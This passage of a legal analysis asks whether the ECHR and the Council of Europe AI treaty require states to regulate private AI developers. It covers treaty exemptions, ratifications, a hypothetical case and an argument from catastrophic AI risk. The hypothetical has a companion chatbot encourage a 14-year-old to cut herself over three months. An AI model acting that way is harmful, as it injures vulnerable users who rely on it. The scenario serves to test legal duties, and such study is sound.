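The AI Act's duties take effect in stages over several years, and the EU can change the timetable by ordinary legislation without amending its declaration. Anyone who relies on the declaration therefore has to check which duties applied when the harm occurred.

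Ukraine declared only that it would take other appropriate measures consistent with the treaty's purpose, without naming a law, regulator or code. A Ukrainian AI company cannot tell from the declaration what it will have to do, and a person harmed by the company will find no standard in it to cite against the company.

### Development before release

Neither declaration clearly covers what a developer does before it releases a system. The EU's list of activities does not include training a model, though "using" might cover a company whose staff work with its own unreleased model. Ukraine's wording neither includes nor excludes development. A rule about release can still affect earlier work, for example if a company may sell a system only after documenting how it was built. EU data protection law also applies when a developer trains a model on personal data.

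The duty in Article 3(1)(b) is broader than the EU's list because it covers activities throughout an AI system's lifecycle. According to the Council of Europe report, that lifecycle runs from design to retirement and includes model building and testing. As written, the duty would therefore require both Ukraine and the EU to address risks from development as well.

Article 3(3) undoes much of this by exempting research and development, subject to two conditions. The system must not yet be available for use, and testing must not have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer that trained a model on its own computers and tested it on invented data would probably qualify, but one that tried out an unreleased medical chatbot on real patients would not. Letting an AI agent act on live websites during testing might well fail the second condition too.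 The article does not specify how great the potential for interference has to be, so a strict government could apply the treaty to a good deal of testing and a lenient one to very little.

According to the Council of Europe report, once a developer makes a system available, the system should in principle comply with the treaty, including in its design and development. For an ordinary commercial product, the exemption therefore postpones scrutiny of the developer's work. It protects developers more fully when they never release a model, even though such a model could still cause harm if, for example, criminals stole it.

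The ECHR has no equivalent exemption. If building a model endangered lives, a claimant could argue that the duty to regulate applied from the start, because the Court's requirements for dangerous activities extend to setting them up. She would have to show that the danger was real, but not that the product was on sale. The ECHR may therefore offer a better argument than the 2024 treaty for harm that occurs before release.

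### National security and bans

Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the AI treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests. The exclusion depends on the activity's purpose, not who performs it, so it can cover a private company that builds surveillance software for an intelligence agency. If the company sells the same software to a chain of shops, the treaty applies to that use. The treaty also covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, but it does not cover national defence at all.

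Many critics objected to this blanket exclusion, and Ævarsdóttir found it harder to accept than the compromise on companies. The ECHR allows states to restrict some rights for national security, but they must justify each restriction as lawful, necessary and proportionate. The AI treaty requires excluded activities to comply with international law, so a member state that relied on the exclusion would still be accountable to the Court.

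Article 16(4) of the treaty requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other appropriate measures for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party decides which uses are incompatible and what to do about them. PACE's legal affairs committee proposed requiring parties to set up mechanisms for bans, moratoria or limitations instead, but the final text kept the weaker duty to assess.

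Article 16(4) covers uses of AI, so it does not require a government to consider halting a model's development. It is also in Chapter V, one of the chapters that a party taking the second option need not apply to ordinary companies. Such a party might have to consider banning emotion recognition in police stations but not in private offices, unless it treated a similar assessment as one of its "other appropriate measures".

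### Signatures and ratifications

A state that signs the treaty must also ratify it to become a party. The Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories in late October 2026. Fifteen are member states of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other six are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed individually.

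Only two signatories have ratified the treaty. The EU did so in May 2026 and Bosnia and Herzegovina on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The organisation's November list showed no further ratifications. The negotiators allowed flexibility in order to attract countries outside Europe, but so far five such countries have signed and none has ratified.

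The treaty can enter into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and a three-month waiting period. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. As of early December 2026, the treaty still needs three more ratifications, at least two of them by member states, so it cannot enter into force before spring 2027.

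The Dutch database shows that the United Kingdom and Norway have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and that France has not signed. Some websites report otherwise. An August 2025 update to an article by Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, listed all three among the states that had ratified and gave 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force. For now, anyone in these three countries who wants to argue that their government must regulate an AI company has to rely on the ECHR.

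## Testing the duty on a private AI company

Private activities often harm people, and that harm alone does not prove that a state has breached a positive obligation. Before finding a breach, the Court asks what the authorities knew, whether their inaction contributed to the harm and what they could reasonably have done.

The AI treaty's Explanatory Report confuses this point by calling the duty to protect human rights an obligation of result and not of means. Academic critics object that this description is wrong if the result is the prevention of all harm, and accurate but not much use if the result is only that the state regulates, because the state still chooses what the rules contain.

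A complaint about a private AI company would meet eight questions, roughly in this order, though the Court often merges some of them:

| Question | The complaint fails if |
|---|---|
| Did the state have jurisdiction over the victim? | she was outside its territory and control |
| Is she a victim, and did she use the remedies at home? | the product did not affect her personally, or she skipped a remedy that might have worked |
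| Is a right engaged seriously enough? | the harm was minor |
| Did the authorities know of the risk, or ought they to have known? | nobody had reason to suspect it |
| Is the state's inaction linked to the harm? | the harm had nothing to do with what the state left undone |
| Was there a reasonable measure with a real prospect of reducing the harm? | every measure would have been futile or too burdensome |
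| Did the state exceed its margin of appreciation? | it weighed the interests and made a defensible choice |
| Could the state have acted without violating the company's rights? | only a disproportionate restriction would have helped |

### A companion chatbot and a child

Suppose Mira, a 14-year-old in a member state, subscribes to a companion chatbot, a product that imitates a friend. The developer is American but sells subscriptions through a subsidiary in her country. Over three months the chatbot encourages her to cut herself, and she suffers permanent nerve damage. A year earlier, doctors in her country had publicly warned about such products, and parents abroad had sued over similar injuries. No authority in her country supervises companion chatbots.

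Jurisdiction is simple because Mira lives on the state's territory. The developer's nationality does not matter, since she is complaining about her own government's failure to control a product on its market. But she could not bring this complaint against another member state, even if the developer had trained the model there.

The Court confirmed that limit in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), in which six young people living in Portugal complained about climate change. According to the Court's press release, *The Court has declared inadmissible the applications lodged against Portugal* (2024), the Grand Chamber accepted that states have ultimate control over private emissions on their territory and that those emissions affect people abroad. But it held that only Portugal had jurisdiction over the applicants. To have jurisdiction over someone outside its territory,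 a state must control that person, and controlling their interests is not enough.

The complaint against Portugal also failed, because the applicants had not tried the Portuguese courts. The Court held that applicants who merely doubt a remedy must still try it unless it is obviously futile. Mira's parents should therefore sue in their national courts first. Suppose they sue both the subsidiary and the state, and lose because the consumer statute covers only physical goods and no official had the job of supervising chatbots.

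Mira is plainly a victim, since the product injured her. If she had died, her parents could have complained as her next of kin. A parent whose child uses the same chatbot without harm would find it much harder to qualify. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), its main climate judgment, the Court repeated that it accepts complaints about future violations only in highly exceptional circumstances. The applicant must offer "reasonable and convincing evidence" that the violation will affect her personally.

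Mira's best claim is under Article 8, which protects physical and mental integrity as part of private life. Her lasting injury should be serious enough for Article 8 to apply, but a few insults from the chatbot probably would not be. A claim under Article 2 would be harder. When someone survives, the Court asks whether the activity by its very nature put her life at real and imminent risk, and whether her injuries appeared life-threatening at the time. Using a chatbot probably would not meet the first test.

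Mira may lose little by relying on Article 8 rather than Article 2. The Court explained in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that, in environmental cases under Article 8, it has largely applied the principles it developed for dangerous activities under Article 2. She would be asking the Court to extend that approach from pollution to software.

She has to show that the authorities knew or ought to have known about the danger of such products, but not that they knew of her in particular. The foreign lawsuits are weaker evidence than the doctors' warning because their allegations may not yet have been proved, but together they gave the government good reason to investigate. After *Cannavacciuolo*, it could not easily defend itself by citing uncertainty it had never tried to resolve.

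The government would probably argue that Mira was already depressed and would have hurt herself anyway. She does not have to disprove this, because the Court requires only that reasonable measures "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm".

She would still need chat logs and medical records to show that the chatbot contributed. Weak medical evidence has damaged several climate complaints. Columbia Law School's *The ECtHR’s Climate Jurisprudence in 2025* (2026) records that the Court noted the lack of medical certificates in three cases. In a fourth, the Court found that the applicant's three certificates did not establish a link between her conditions and her complaint.

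The Court can relax the burden of proof when only the government has the relevant information. In Mira's case, however, the developer has the logs. If national law gave her no way to obtain them, she could also complain about that, relying on *K.U. v. Finland*.

The state also had a reasonable measure available. It could have put its consumer regulator in charge of companion chatbots, with power to require safeguards to stop them encouraging self-harm and to halt sales if the developer refused. Such orders would be practical to enforce because the developer has a local subsidiary. But the state would not have to read every conversation or guarantee that no chatbot ever fails, because that would be a disproportionate burden.

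The government's margin of appreciation would be narrower than usual because the case concerns a child's bodily safety. The Council of Europe handbook says that where individuals bear a heavy burden on behalf of the community, the state must justify the situation with detailed and rigorous data. A government that defended light regulation as good for the economy would therefore need evidence that it had considered the harm to children.

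The Court would also check whether the authorities had considered all the competing interests. Mira's government could not rely on *Hatton*, because it never examined companion chatbots and so has no considered decision to defend.

The developer might argue that the chatbot's output is its own expression under Article 10, and that an order to stop sales interferes with its property. The Court has not decided whether an AI model's output counts as its developer's expression. Even if it does count, the ECHR allows proportionate restrictions on both rights, and protecting children's health is a legitimate reason to restrict them. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court repeated that financial imperatives, and even ownership, should not take priority over environmental protection. A child's safety seems at least as good a reason to limit property rights.

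A rule requiring safeguards for minors would probably survive a challenge by the developer. A ban on all companion chatbots, including those for adults, would be much harder to justify.

On these facts Mira would probably win under Article 8, but the judgment would support only the weak form of the argument, because the state could comply by extending its consumer law to software and giving the regulator enough staff. To establish the strong form, she would have to show that general law could not have protected her, perhaps because only the developer could make the chatbot safe and no general law could force it to do so.

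She could not demand a particular statute either. In *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria* (2025), the applicants argued that Austria had to ban the sale of fossil fuels. Columbia Law School reports that the Court rejected the complaint as manifestly ill-founded and held that Article 8 does not guarantee "a right to a particular mitigation measure".

### Three changes of fact

Without the doctors' warning and the foreign lawsuits, Mira's complaint would probably fail the knowledge requirement. She could argue that anyone should have foreseen the danger of selling children an artificial friend, but the states that lost the earlier cases on industrial hazards generally had much more specific information.

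An effective existing consumer law would also defeat the complaint. If the regulator could order the developer to change the product, and the courts could compensate Mira within a reasonable time, the state would have satisfied the weak form. But its defence would be poor if the regulator had never opened a case on chatbots.

The third change, a foreign developer with no local business, makes the outcome less certain. The state would still have jurisdiction over Mira but would have fewer reasonable measures available. It might require app stores to remove the product or payment companies to stop handling subscriptions. If she had used a free website hosted abroad, the state might have been able to do little more than try to block the site and warn parents and schools. A government that had taken those steps could well win the case.

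### The argument from catastrophic risk

Mira's complaint concerns an injury that has already happened. A complaint that advanced AI might one day kill everyone has no injured person and no agreed estimate of the danger. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, nevertheless argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of that danger. The three Hong Kong law professors reason as follows:

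1. AI may threaten humanity with extinction, and although there is no scientific consensus on the probability, experts generally agree that it is not zero.
2. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. The article treats this as a general principle of international law.
3. The right to life includes a duty to protect people from threats, whether the state or a private company creates them. Precaution extends that duty to grave threats that remain uncertain.
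4. States must therefore assess the risks of AI development and regulate it.

Druzin and colleagues base the content of that regulation on the Court's own requirements for dangerous activities, such as licensing and supervision. They also suggest keeping AI products off the market until developers fully understand their potential adverse effects, including any existential threat. They concede that a precautionary principle that reverses the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support.

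Opponents of such regulation say it would sacrifice definite benefits to prevent a speculative harm, and that governments should wait until they know more. The article replies that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a version of it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That is a reasonable defence of regulation as policy, but a claimant in Strasbourg has to show that the ECHR requires the regulation.

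Druzin and colleagues reject the "real and immediate risk" test as too narrow for threats to society at large. The Court did develop that test in *Osman* to protect particular people, but it also applies a threshold to dangerous activities. In *Cannavacciuolo*, it required a "real and imminent" risk to life. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, it held that the same threshold governs climate complaints under Article 2, and that the threat must be "sufficiently ascertainable" and fairly close in place and time to the harm.

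The judgments the article treats as precautionary mostly involved familiar physical hazards, such as a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes. The Court did invoke the precautionary principle in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), but that case followed a cyanide spill at a gold mine, and the Court decided it under Article 8.

To show that a catastrophic threat from AI is ascertainable, a claimant could point to a 2022 survey, cited by Druzin and colleagues, in which over a third of AI researchers said that AI could this century cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey is some evidence, but the Court would probably give more weight to experiments or incidents that showed how such a catastrophe could happen. A claim that fails today could succeed later if stronger evidence emerges.

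The article draws much of its support from outside Europe. The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 36 extended the right to life to reasonably foreseeable threats, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights endorsed precaution in an advisory opinion. However, both bodies endorsed precaution for environmental harm, and it is the article that extends it to AI. The European Court of Human Rights tries to interpret the ECHR in harmony with other international law, but it is not bound by how other bodies read similar treaties.

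The UN decision in *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) also offers limited support. Druzin and colleagues cite it because the committee considered threats to life from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. But the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders.

### How far the climate rulings carry over

*KlimaSeniorinnen* is the best European authority for a duty to regulate a diffuse, worldwide risk. In a case brought by four older women and an association with more than 2,000 female members, the Court found that Switzerland had violated Article 8, even though greenhouse gases come from countless sources, many of them ordinary activities.

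The judgment also comes close to the strong form of the argument, because the Court specified what the rules should contain. It said states should have a binding national framework with a timetable for carbon neutrality, interim targets, and a carbon budget or an equivalent way of quantifying future emissions. Switzerland had missed its 2020 target, voters had rejected a new law in 2021, and a stopgap law set targets only until 2024.

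Some of this reasoning would apply to advanced AI. The Court was concerned that short-term interests would prevail over those of future generations, who have no part in today's decisions, and the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI raises the same concern. AI should be easier to regulate than emissions in one respect, because far fewer organisations can build the most advanced models.

However, the Court relied heavily on a consensus about climate change, and the claim about AI has no similar consensus behind it. No government in the case disputed the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. States had also accepted the Paris Agreement's temperature goals and committed to carbon neutrality. The Court cited these commitments as a reason to narrow the margin of appreciation over climate targets, while leaving states a wide choice of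 means. The AI treaty contains no comparable target, so the Court would have to devise one itself, which it is unlikely to do.

Causation also differs between climate change and AI. Switzerland argued that its own emissions made little difference to the climate, but the Court did not accept this as an excuse. Emissions add up, so every reduction helps a little, whereas a single AI system might cause a catastrophe by itself. If the only company able to build that system were in California, Swiss rules on training models might have no real prospect of preventing the catastrophe. The claim is stronger against a state that has such a developer on its territory.

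Even on climate change, the Court avoided deciding whether Switzerland's failings engaged the right to life. It considered the application of that right "more questionable" than that of Article 8, although it cited research attributing tens of thousands of premature deaths in Europe to heatwaves since 2000. A right-to-life claim about an AI catastrophe that has not happened would therefore be especially difficult.

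Individuals would struggle to bring the claim. In climate cases, the Court requires individual applicants to show a high intensity of exposure and a pressing need for individual protection. The four Swiss women did not meet that standard, and no other individual had met it in the climate cases decided by February 2026, according to Columbia Law School. Extinction would affect everybody, so it is hard to see how one person could show that she was especially exposed.

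An association might have a better chance. To bring a climate complaint, it must be lawfully established, be dedicated to defending human rights and genuinely represent the people affected. It does not have to show that its members would qualify as victims themselves. But the Court created this rule specifically for climate change, and a group concerned about AI would have to persuade the Court to extend it.

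The limits on jurisdiction would still apply. In *Duarte Agostinho*, the Court accepted that climate change was "of a truly existential nature for humankind" but still refused to let people in Portugal bring complaints against other states. Druzin and colleagues rely on the Inter-American Court's view that a state can be responsible for harm its activities cause abroad. That part of their argument fails under the ECHR as the Court now interprets it. Someone in Paris could complain about France's failure to regulate a dangerous model there, but someone in Lisbon could not.

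That position may change. According to a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, the ruling followed earlier cases but may not have been inevitable, because the Grand Chamber does not normally hear cases that are bound to be inadmissible.

A claimant could make a narrower argument from *Case of Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025), which concerned licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. The Court held that before a state authorises a potentially dangerous activity of this kind, it must assess the environmental effects in good faith and on the best available science. As Columbia Law School explains, the assessment must include emissions from burning the oil and gas abroad. By analogy, a government assessing an advanced AI model would have to consider the danger to people in other countries, even though they could not bring a complaint against that government.

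The analogy has two weaknesses. First, governments do not generally license the training of AI models, so there may be no official decision that requires an assessment. Second, the Court found no violation by Norway, because a full assessment could still take place before production began. A government could likewise wait to assess an AI model until just before release, which would be too late if the danger arose during training or the developer's own use of the model. Still, a duty to assess the risk is easier to defend than a duty to license or ban advanced AI, because a claimant would need to show credible signs of danger but would not have to prove that a catastrophe was likely.
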